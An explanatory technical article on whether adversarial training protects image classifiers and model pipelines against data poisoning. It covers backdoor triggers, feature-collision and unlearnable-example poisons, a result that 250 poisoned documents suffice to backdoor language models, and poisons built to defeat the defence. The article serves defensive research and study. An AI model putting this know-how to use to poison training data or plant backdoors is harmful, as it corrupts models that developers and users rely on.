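# Adversarial training against data poisoning: protection, cost, and transfer across a pipeline of models

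## Data poisoning, adversarial training and model pipelines

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters some training examples, or adds new ones, so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves. Researchers devised adversarial training to defend against a different attack, in which someone tampers with the inputs to a model already in use. It trains the model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to be as hard as possible for the model at that point in training. Researchers have since tried it against poisoning too, and they disagree about how well it works.

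Most of the experiments use image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat". The label depends on the classifier's weights, millions of numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss. The loss is a score that rises as the model's answers move away from the correct labels. Anyone who controls the training pictures or their labels therefore has some control over the weights. Strangers can gain this control when training data is scraped automatically from the internet, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) records campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and a case in which doctored ransomware samples led the VirusTotal service to misclassify a whole ransomware family.

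### The kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose someone adds a faint pattern to every picture in a public collection of animal photographs, one pattern for cats and another for dogs. A model trained on the collection can then tell the classes apart by the patterns alone and learn next to nothing about the animals, so it fails on new photographs, which have no pattern. Pictures altered in this way are known as unlearnable examples. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, class them as a form of data protection because they spoil a collection for anyone who trains on it without permission.

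Targeted poisoning tries to make a model misclassify one chosen input without altering that input. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a particular photograph of a dog "cat". In one method, feature collision, the attacker takes a few real cat photographs and changes their pixels slightly until the network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the dog photograph. The altered photographs are still labelled "cat", and any human checker would agree with the labels. After training on them, the model also labels the dog photograph "cat" because its representation is close to theirs.

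A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a road-sign classifier. The attacker adds a sticker to a few training pictures of stop signs and relabels them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classifies clean stop signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. Unlike the targeted attacker, a backdoor attacker must also get the trigger into the input after training, in this case by putting a sticker on a real stop sign.

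A developer can usually notice availability poisoning from the drop in accuracy, but not targeted or backdoor poisoning. Gao and colleagues planted a small checkerboard trigger in a standard set of photographs and trained a network on them without any defence. The network's clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test pictures) was 94.82%, and the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's answer) was 100%.

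### What the attacker controls

Three quantities describe how strong a poisoning attack is, and results from different papers are hard to compare without them.

The poison rate is the share of the training data under the attacker's control. In the checkerboard experiment it was 0.5%, or 250 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The same researchers used 5% for other triggers. The rate can be misleading for very large datasets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree. This was despite the poison rate being more than twenty times lower for the largest models than for the smallest, because the largest had trained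 on that much more clean data.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to one input. For images, researchers usually state it as the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes within a budget of 8 are hard to see. The attacker and the defender each have a budget, and the two can differ. A small per-pixel budget does not describe a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged.

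*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both, and puts most backdoors in the last group. Clean-label poisoning, which alters only inputs, is harder to carry out but suits cases where someone else does the labelling. In malware detection, for example, NIST notes that anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, while antivirus tools label it.

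### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training came out of work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone alters slightly at test time so that a finished model gets them wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

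Here $x$ is a picture drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the loss and $\delta$ is a change to the picture. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, and the pictures within that limit form the "ball" around $x$. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed change can cause with the current weights. The expectation is the average of this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to make that average as low as possible.

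Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, which, despite its name, climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells how the loss responds to each pixel value, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the ball. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. One training step, followed through a single pixel value of 120, goes like this:

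1. Start at a random point in the ball. The pixel may lie anywhere from 112 to 128; say it starts at 117.
2. Compute the gradient, keep only its sign, and move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If that direction is up, 117 becomes 119.
3. Clip any value that has left its range back to the edge, then repeat from step 2 until seven steps are done. If the direction stays the same, the pixel climbs to 127 by the fifth step, and clipping holds it at 128 for the last two.
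4. Put the altered picture in the original's place, keep the label, and make an ordinary update to the weights.

Adversarial training repeats its search for a perturbation each time it returns to an image, because the model's weights have changed since the last search. The search adds seven gradient computations to each update, and these make up most of the method's computation.

The update in step 4 ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, this is safe for smooth functions, because the gradient at the inner maximum still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and seven steps only approximate the maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. They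 also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a single run rarely misses a much worse perturbation nearby. A search with only one large step needs less computation, but at larger perturbation budgets the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produced and had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

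Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on adversarial examples within the budget, was 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. These are test-time results from 2017 for networks trained on unpoisoned data.

### Why it might help against poisoning, and why that is not obvious

Suppose the faint patterns in the animal photographs change no pixel by more than 8. If the defender also trains with a budget of 8, the inner search can erase a pattern. A model that relies on the pattern then has a high loss, so training pushes it towards features that such small changes cannot remove, such as the outline of a cat. The pattern is an extreme case of a non-robust feature, one that helps to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A theorem supports this intuition by relating the loss under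 attack to clean accuracy when the budgets match. Defenders hope for similar protection against backdoors, since a model that keeps its answer when the picture changes should also keep it when a sticker appears.

But a poisoner moves first. An attacker at test time faces a finished model and looks for a bad $\delta$. A poisoner chooses the data and lets the training run produce the weights. Geiping and colleagues write the targeted version as two nested problems:

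$$\min_{x_p} L(\theta(x_p),\,x_t,\,y_t)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(x_p)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L(\theta,\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

The attacker picks the poisoned pictures $x_p$ so that a model trained on them, with weights $\theta(x_p)$, assigns the wrong label $y_t$ to the chosen picture $x_t$. The defender's objective does not include $x_t$. The attacker leaves that picture unaltered at test time, so a model whose prediction stays the same under small changes to $x_t$ can still mislabel it.

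The poison is also already in the data when adversarial training begins. The method builds a ball around each picture it receives and keeps the label that comes with it. If a stop sign with a sticker is labeled "speed limit", adversarial training teaches the model to give the attacker's answer for that picture and for every picture within ε of it. The inner search cannot remove the sticker, because the sticker is far larger than ε. Results before 2022 were discouraging. Gao and colleagues cite one earlier study in which adversarial training did poorly against backdoors and another in which it made them stronger. Geiping and colleagues concluded that defending against poisoning requires a modified form of adversarial training that simulates poisoning attacks during training.

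### Links between models

A pipeline is a system of several models that depend on one another. Suppose a small company builds an assistant that answers questions about photographs. It downloads an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and continues training it on its own photographs. It also has a larger commercial model write thousands of questions and answers about those photographs, and trains a language model on them. When the assistant is in use, the language model receives the encoder's numbers and writes the reply. This one product combines inherited weights, generated training data, and one model's output used as another's input at run time.

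Poison can travel along each link between models in a pipeline. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on published encoders whose backdoors reappear in the classifiers that other people build from them, even after further training. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents a poison for generated data that worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which model trained on it. At run time, a disturbed encoder misleads the language model that uses its output. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects mostly test-time examples of this, but in one the attacker poisons the encoder itself, so that it represents pictures with a trigger as something else, which the language model then describes.

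If the company adversarially trains its encoder, only that training run changes. The language model still trains on the same questions and answers, including any poison they contain. The encoder's adversarial training can therefore protect the language model only through the numbers the encoder sends it.

### Where adversarial training stands among the defences

Geiping and colleagues divide poisoning defences into three families. Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. It is easy to add, but it assumes that only a small part of the data is poisoned, and it is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows how the filter measures abnormality can craft poison that scores as normal. Robust training changes the training procedure to reduce the effect of any poison left in the data. It includes adversarial training, as well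 as methods that blend images together, add noise to the weight updates, or train many models on separate slices of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Robust training usually lowers accuracy. Model repair works on the trained network, for instance by reconstructing a trigger or pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and often needs trustworthy clean data to restore the accuracy lost in the process. Abbasi and colleagues add another group, filters that inspect inputs at run time.

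Adversarial training has an uncertain place among robust-training defences against poisoning. Abbasi and colleagues say it suppresses some patch and transformation triggers, but warn that training-time defences in general can miss triggers that vary between images, or attacks that poison very little of the data. They recommend combining such defences with filtering and checks on the finished model. In its chapter on predictive AI, NIST recommends adversarial training against test-time attacks but does not list it as a defence against poisoning. Wang and Luan also leave it out of their lists of poisoning defences, and consider most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label poisons and stealthy backdoors. These omissions are only weak evidence against adversarial training, since they may only mean that few people use it for this purpose.

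Writers on language models also give only limited support to adversarial training as a defense against poisoning. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mainly present data cleaning as the defense against poisoning and adversarial training as the defense against attacks through the prompt. According to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, adversarial training prevents poisoning "to some extent" but does not guarantee protection against sophisticated attacks.

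The strongest endorsement of adversarial training is as a defence against availability poisoning. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) calls it the most straightforward defence against unlearnable examples, because their noise always stays within a small budget.

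## How adversarial training undoes small perturbations spread over the training data

If an attacker alters every picture in a training set but leaves the labels correct, checking labels doesn't help, and a filter that caught every altered picture would leave nothing to train on. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proposed that a developer could keep these pictures and still learn an accurate model by using adversarial training on the poisoned set as it stands. They supported the proposal with a theorem and experiments on six attacks. Their results concern availability poisoning, and the accuracies below are for unaltered test pictures unless stated otherwise.

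### The theorem

The argument compares two averages. The ordinary risk of a model $f$ is its average loss on the inputs as they stand. The adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss within the budget $\varepsilon$, which adversarial training lowers. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the clean data and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the poisoned data. If the attacker moved no input by more than $\varepsilon$ and left every label correct, then for any model

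$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(\hat{x}+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The left side is the ordinary risk on clean data, which the developer wants to lower but cannot compute from a poisoned collection. The right side is the adversarial risk on the poisoned data, which the developer can lower by training on that data. Lowering it also lowers the upper bound on the clean risk.

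Suppose the attacker changed a clean picture $x$ into $\hat{x}$. The two are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so $x$ lies inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\hat{x}$. The inner maximum in adversarial training is taken over this whole ball, so it is at least as large as the loss at $x$. This holds for every picture, and therefore for the average. For example, suppose the attacker raised a pixel value from 120 to 128. A defender with a budget of 8 searches from 120 to 136, which includes the original value, while a defender with a budget of 4 searches from 124 to 132 and misses it.

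Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions, which they compare using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the farthest any input has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They make this distance infinite if any label changes. The theorem holds for any way of measuring changes to an input, which matters for one of their experiments.

The proof needs each assumption. If the attacker also changed labels, a low loss around $\hat{x}$ would mean only that the model gives the attacker's label there, as with the relabelled stop signs. If the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, the clean picture may lie outside the ball, and the inequality can fail. A larger budget keeps the inequality true but makes it looser, because the search then covers many pictures that the model will never be shown. The bound is useful only if training can make the adversarial risk low, which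 the theorem does not guarantee, so attackers can look for poison on which that risk stays high.

The numerical guarantee is weak even without poison. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8. Its clean accuracy was 82.17%, and its robust accuracy was 46.99% against AutoAttack, a strong combination of test-time attacks. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the theorem guarantees only that clean accuracy is no lower than robust accuracy. Here that means a guarantee of at most 47%, which is 35 points below the network's actual clean accuracy.

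The theorem differs from practice in two more ways, both of which the 2021 paper lists among its limitations. The model is trained on a finite sample of pictures, so a low adversarial risk on that sample may not carry over to new ones. The seven-step search also only approximates the worst perturbation. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to try adversarial training, but only experiments can show how much accuracy it restores.

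### An example with 30,000 weak features

A simple model with two classes, +1 and −1, shows what adversarial training does to the features. Each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and 30,000 weak features, which average only +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the notation of Tao and colleagues, $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=30{,}000$.

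The strong feature alone gives the right class 84.1% of the time, while a single weak feature does so 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance. All 30,000 weak features together give the right class 95.8% of the time, so a classifier trained to maximize accuracy relies heavily on them. But an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta=0.02$ can move the average of every weak feature from +0.01 to −0.01 in the first class, and from −0.01 to +0.01 in the second. The same change hardly affects the strong feature.

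The best classifier for such data multiplies each feature by its average in the first class, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive.

- **Trained on clean data.** The weights are 1 and 0.01. The average score is $1+30{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=4$. The variance is $1^2+30{,}000\times0.01^2=4$, so the standard deviation is 2. The average lies two standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.
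- **Trained on poisoned data.** The weights on the weak features are now −0.01. The average score is $1-3=-2$ and the standard deviation is still 2. The average lies one standard deviation below zero, and accuracy is 15.9%.
- **Adversarially trained on poisoned data.** The weak features get a weight of 0. The average score is 1, the standard deviation is 1, and accuracy is 84.1%.

The poisoned classifier would still score 97.7% on data poisoned in the same way, so a developer who tested it only on held-out pictures from the same collection would see nothing wrong.

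Adversarial training drives the weak features' weights to zero because a weight of either sign can be made to count against the correct class. In the poisoned first class, a weak feature averages −0.01, so ordinary training gives it a negative weight. The defender's search can raise that average by 0.02, to +0.01, where a negative weight counts against the correct class. A positive weight would do even worse, because the search would lower the average to −0.03. The strong feature keeps its weight because the search can reduce its average only from 1 to 0.98.

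On clean data, the same search would move a weak feature from +0.01 to −0.01, so adversarial training would also discard the weak features and reach the same 84.1%. The defence therefore accounts for the whole drop from 97.7% to 84.1% in this example, and the poison causes no further loss.

An attacker can also push the weak features the opposite way, raising their average from 0.01 to 0.03, so that the classifier gives them too much weight. This does little harm here, since ordinary training still reaches 97.1% accuracy with 30,000 features. The search in adversarial training subtracts 0.02 from the inflated average, returning it to 0.01, so the classifier gives the weak features about the right weight and reaches 97.7%. The classifier also remains vulnerable to tampering at test time. Tao and colleagues showed this in a 2022 paper by building poison that leaves clean accuracy high while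 lowering robust accuracy.

### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison, Tao and colleagues gave both attacker and defender a budget of 8 and trained ResNet-18 networks on fully poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Two of the attacks alter each picture separately, using a network already trained on clean data. One makes that network predict a wrong class, always the same one for a given label, like the reversed features in the example. The other makes the correct class easier to predict, like the inflated features. Two more attacks have the same two effects but add a single pattern to every picture in a class. A fifth adds a random pattern for each class and needs no network. The last, an older method called L2C, trains a second network to generate the perturbations.

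The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. "Noise training" means adding fresh random noise, also within a budget of 8, to each picture during training.

| Change to the training pictures | Standard training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Towards a wrong class, each picture separately | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
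| Towards the right class, each picture separately | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| Towards a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| Towards the right class, one pattern per class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| Random pattern for each class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so several of these attacks leave a standard network useless. Adversarial training brings accuracy under all six attacks to within 2.4 points of what it achieves on clean pictures. Two of the poisoned runs beat the clean one, but each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Pushing each picture towards its own class does less damage (61% against 16%), which agrees with the two-class example.

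The attack that needs the least computation is among the most damaging. The random patterns took about six seconds to compute and did more harm than L2C, which took 7,412 minutes, a little over five days. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that random noise drawn separately for each picture, again within a budget of 8, left accuracy at 90.52%. The damage comes from a link between the pattern and the label, which noise training leaves in place. In the two-class example, random changes to a weak feature average out to zero, so the reversed average stays at −0.01. Adversarial training instead changes the feature in the one direction that makes it misleading.

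Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training also helped in other settings. They trained four other architectures on the same set of poisoned pictures, which had been made with a network called VGG-16. Adversarial training raised accuracy substantially in nearly every combination. The exception was DenseNet-121 with the random patterns, which had no effect on that network even without adversarial training. Adversarial training also helped on a small set of larger photographs of bulbuls and jellyfish with a budget of about 25, and for networks that learn from rotated pictures instead of human labels. They also tested two newer variants of adversarial training. FAT, which uses milder perturbations, did slightly better than the original on most of the attacks, at 84% to 89%, while GAIRAT did worse in every case, at 80% to 83%.

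### What the network learns from the poison

Fowl and colleagues studied what a network learns from poison that pushes pictures towards a wrong class. Their experiments support the explanation that the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class, over the alternative that the altered pictures are so unlike natural ones that nothing learned from them carries over. They altered dog pictures so that a network trained on clean data classified them as cats, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the label "dog". The new network classified clean pictures of cats as dogs, because it had learned real cat features under that label.

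A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures with their original labels reached 6.25% accuracy on clean test pictures, which is below random guessing. The same model reached 75.69% when trained on those pictures with the labels that the poison-making network assigned to them. This is good evidence that the poison works through non-robust features. A defender cannot relabel the pictures this way, because doing so requires the network that made the poison.

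Another of their measurements connects this to the theorem. Networks trained on the poison fitted 99.99% of the poisoned training pictures but correctly classified only 6.16% of the clean originals. Since each original is within 8 of its poisoned copy at every pixel, nearly every original is an adversarial example for a poisoned network. The inner search of adversarial training looks for such examples near the training pictures.

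### How large a budget the defender needs

The theorem requires a defender's budget at least as large as the attacker's, but in practice a smaller one is often enough. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Tao and colleagues measured a perturbation by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attacker's budget was 0.5. The best budget for the defender was about 0.4 against the fixed patterns computed from a network, about 0.25 against perturbations made separately for each picture, and about 0.1 against random patterns. Larger budgets slightly lowered accuracy, and budgets that were too small left much of the poison's effect in place.

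*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) found the same with six poisons, some of them new, and an attacker's budget of 1. At a defender's budget of 0.5, every poisoned network came within about two points of the 81.19% that adversarial training reached on clean data. At smaller defender's budgets, the paper's own poison was the strongest, holding accuracy to 57.08% at 0.25 and 33.22% at 0.125. Each value in that poison's noise is a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours, a pattern that image networks learn very quickly.

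The two-class example suggests why a defender can succeed with half the attacker's budget. The attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.02, but 0.01 of that only cancels the feature's original average. The other 0.01 is a false signal, which a defender with a budget of 0.01 can erase. With a budget of 0.005, adversarial training still leaves half of the false weight on each weak feature, and accuracy is only about 35%.

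How far the defender's budget can fall below the attacker's depends on the poison. The table shows clean accuracies from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an attacker's budget of 8. A defender's budget of 0 means standard training. Error-minimising noise, in the second row, is an early form of unlearnable example that lowers the loss on each image so that little seems left to learn.

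| Training data | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Poison of Fowl and colleagues | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |

A budget of 2 completely undoes the autoregressive noise but does almost nothing against the poison of Fowl and colleagues. Each extra unit of budget lowers accuracy on clean data, so a developer who knew which poison was present could keep several points of accuracy by using the smallest budget that works against it, but usually nobody knows. Three other poisons tested in the same paper hold accuracy below 40% at a budget of 4, which looks good in this table, and one of them still keeps accuracy to 70.56% at a matched budget of 8.

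### When the budget has the wrong shape

A budget fixes which parts of the input may change, as well as by how much. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that Harshay Shah and colleagues built in 2020 to study why networks prefer simple features. Each image is a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph, and zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. Standard networks learn to rely on the digit and ignore the photograph. When the test images have random digits, the networks' accuracy drops to about 49%, roughly chance for two classes.

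The digit acts as a very strong poison for anyone who wants the network to learn cars and trucks. Shah's group tried adversarial training, but it failed, with accuracy between 49% and 52% when the digits were random. They allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size does not turn a zero into a one, so the digit still reliably predicted the label under every perturbation the search could find, and the network could fit the training data without using the photograph.

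Tao and colleagues kept the method but changed the allowed perturbations. They let the digit's pixels take any value and kept the photograph fixed. The search could now replace any digit with any other, which made the digit useless for predicting the label. Accuracy on images with random digits rose to between 88.6% and 91.2% across three architectures. On the ordinary test images, where the digit still matches the label, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 90% because the networks now relied on the photograph.

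The success depended on knowing that the unwanted clue was in the top half of the image. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem's condition that the allowed perturbations must cover the attacker's change, but it does not show a developer how to meet that condition when the poison is unknown.

### The accuracy that does not come back

Fowl and colleagues accept that adversarial training works against their poison, and they found no other defense that did. Adversarial training reached 83.01% accuracy, while the best alternative, adding noise to the weight updates, reached 24.61%. Mixing pairs of pictures together gave 15.86%, and blurring the pictures gave 11.94%. But they object that a network trained in the standard way on clean data reaches 94.56%, so the victim still loses more than 11 points and needs extra computing time. They add that the loss is far greater on ImageNet, a much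 larger collection of photographs.

Most of that loss comes from the defence. In the figures from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, which include this same poison, standard training on clean data gives 94.45% accuracy, adversarial training on clean data gives 85.10%, and adversarial training on the poisoned data gives 82.70%. Adversarial training therefore accounts for 9.35 of the 11.75 points lost, and the poison accounts for the other 2.4. Studies that omit the result for adversarial training on clean data make a poison look stronger than it is. For example, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that its poison holds an adversarially trained network to 74.5%, 21.5 points below training on the original pictures, but part of that gap would exist without the poison.

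This answers the claim that the poison survives the defence, but the developer still loses the 9 points, whether or not the data is poisoned. A developer with a small set of trustworthy test pictures can avoid an unnecessary loss by training in the standard way first, testing the model, and using adversarial training only if clean accuracy has collapsed.

Clean accuracy often doesn't collapse under standard training, because these attacks need to poison almost the whole training set. When Fowl and colleagues left a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images clean, standard training on the mixture reached 88.23% accuracy, about the same as training on the clean fifth alone (87.90%). Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured between 83% and 85% for their six poisons at the same proportion. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 reaches only about 85% on CIFAR-10 even when every image is clean, so it improves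 clean accuracy appreciably against these poisons only when the attacker controls more than about four-fifths of the data.

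## Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

The theorem that supports adversarial training against poisoning covers only clean accuracy, and only when the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. Even then, the theorem is useful only if training can lower the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. Since 2021, researchers have built poisons that exploit each of these limits. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below use CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, and the attacker poisons every training image.

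### Strengthening weak features instead of reversing them

A stability attack poisons training data to lower a model's robust accuracy, which most developers use adversarial training to improve. Tao and colleagues explained the attack in 2022 with the two-class example. In the first class, the strong feature averages 1 and each of the 30,000 weak features averages η = 0.01. The attacker and defender each have a budget of ε = 0.02.

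The attacker raises every average by 0.02, which brings the weak ones to 0.03. The defender's search then lowers every average by 0.02, so adversarial training produces the same classifier that ordinary training would learn from clean data, with a clean accuracy of 97.7%.

An attacker can fool that classifier at test time by lowering each feature by 0.02. This lowers the weak features' averages to −0.01 and the average score to 0.98 − 3 = −2.02. The standard deviation is still 2, so accuracy drops to 15.6%. A classifier that ignored the weak features would still be 83.6% accurate under the same attack. The developer may not notice the problem, because robust accuracy is 97.7% on held-out data from the poisoned collection, where the attack only removes what the poison added.

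To get rid of the weak features, the defender's search has to bring their average of 0.03 down to zero. With a budget of $\varepsilon_d$, adversarial training gives each weak feature a weight proportional to

$$\max(0,\;\eta+\varepsilon-\varepsilon_d)$$

The weight reaches zero only when the defender's budget is $\varepsilon_d=\varepsilon+\eta$, which is 0.03 here. A defender who trains with a budget of 0.025 still has a robust accuracy of only about 35%. A budget of $\varepsilon$ is enough against poison that reverses the weak features.

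Nobody knows η for real pictures, but Tao and colleagues also proved that a budget of 2ε is enough for any data and any poison within ε. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel value from 120 in the clean picture to 128. At test time, someone with a budget of 8 could move the clean value anywhere from 112 to 128. A defender who trains on the poisoned picture with a budget of 8 searches from 120 to 136 and misses the lower half of that range. With a budget of 16, the defender searches from 112 to 144 and covers all of it. The adversarial risk on poisoned data at 2ε is therefore at least as high as the adversarial risk on clean data at ε. This upper bound has the same limitation as the earlier one.

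The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern as the example. The attacker's budget is 8, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Defender's budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Error-minimising noise | 8 | 83.67 | 47.25 |
| Poison of Fowl and colleagues | 8 | 77.35 | 46.13 |
| Stability attack | 8 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
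| Stability attack | 14 | 80.00 | 48.63 |

The older poisons hardly change robust accuracy. The stability attack lowers it by 11.55 points but raises clean accuracy by almost 6, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy would think training had gone unusually well. On three other image datasets, it lowers robust accuracy by between 5 and 16 points and again raises clean accuracy. It also lowers accuracy against a twenty-step attack by 12 to 14 points on each of five architectures other than the one used to make the poison.

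The attack was strongest when Tao and colleagues made the poison with a network that already resisted very small perturbations. This fits the example, in which the weak features withstand any change smaller than η.

Raising the defender's budget to 14 restores robust accuracy, which reaches 48.63%, but clean accuracy is about two points lower than with unpoisoned training at 8. The poison may still have some effect, since a network trained on clean data with a budget of 14 might do better. Other remedies did much worse. Blurring the training pictures, the best of four kinds of data augmentation, reached only 40.07%. Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, also worked best with budgets of 12 and 14. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend a budget about 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's, which assumes that the developer has some idea of the attacker's budget.

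### Making the classes overlap

Stability attacks do not contradict the original theorem, because they do not lower clean accuracy. The attack that Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* is harder to reconcile with it. With both budgets at 8, their attack lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 13.31 points, which is seven times as much as earlier poisons did and as much as discarding 83% of the training data would.

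One poison designed to survive adversarial training creates entangled features, which are features shared by pictures from different classes. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions, both of which leave the labels correct. In both, the attacker finds the average internal representation of each class in a network. One version then changes each picture so that its representation moves away from the average of its own class, while the other moves it towards the average of the nearest other class.

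The theorem still holds for these poisons, but no model can achieve low adversarial risk on the poisoned data. If the poison has moved pictures of cats and dogs closer together, the defender's search can more easily push a cat across the boundary, and no choice of weights prevents this for all pictures.

The two-class example shows the effect if we replace the 30,000 weak features with 10,000 somewhat stronger ones that average 0.03 and keep both budgets at 0.02.

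- **Adversarial training on clean data.** The search lowers the averages from 0.03 to 0.01. They still point to the right class, so the classifier uses them and its clean accuracy is 99.8%.
- **Adversarial training on poisoned data.** The attacker has already lowered the averages to 0.01, and the search can now take them to −0.01. The classifier gives these features no weight, and clean accuracy falls to 84.1%.
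- **Standard training on poisoned data.** Nothing lowers the averages any further. At 0.01 they are still useful, and clean accuracy is 99.8%.

The poison raises the lowest adversarial error that a classifier can reach from 8.1% to 16.9%. The clean error is 15.9%, which is below 16.9%, as the theorem requires. The theorem is a weak constraint on CIFAR-10, where it guarantees only about 47% clean accuracy even without poison. A fall from 85% into the seventies is therefore consistent with it.

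Real networks show the same odd result as the last line of the example. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that, with entangled features, standard training still reached 91.96% accuracy, compared with 94.45% on clean data. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 reached 75.72%, compared with 85.10%. This 9.4-point loss is smaller than the one Wen and colleagues measured, but it still makes the defence counterproductive for a developer who cares only about clean accuracy. Going back to standard training is not safe either, because Wen and colleagues also demonstrate a hybrid poison that attacks standard and adversarially trained networks at once.

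### Exceeding the defender's budget

The theorem does not cover an attacker with a larger budget than the defender's. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, gave the attacker a budget of 32 and the defender a budget of 8. Their poison, ADVIN, pushes all pictures of one class towards the same wrong class, for instance planes towards cars and cars towards birds. They make it with an adversarially trained network so that adversarial training will not discard the added car features. The victim network then learns to treat car features as signs of a plane, and fails on unpoisoned pictures of planes, which lack those features.

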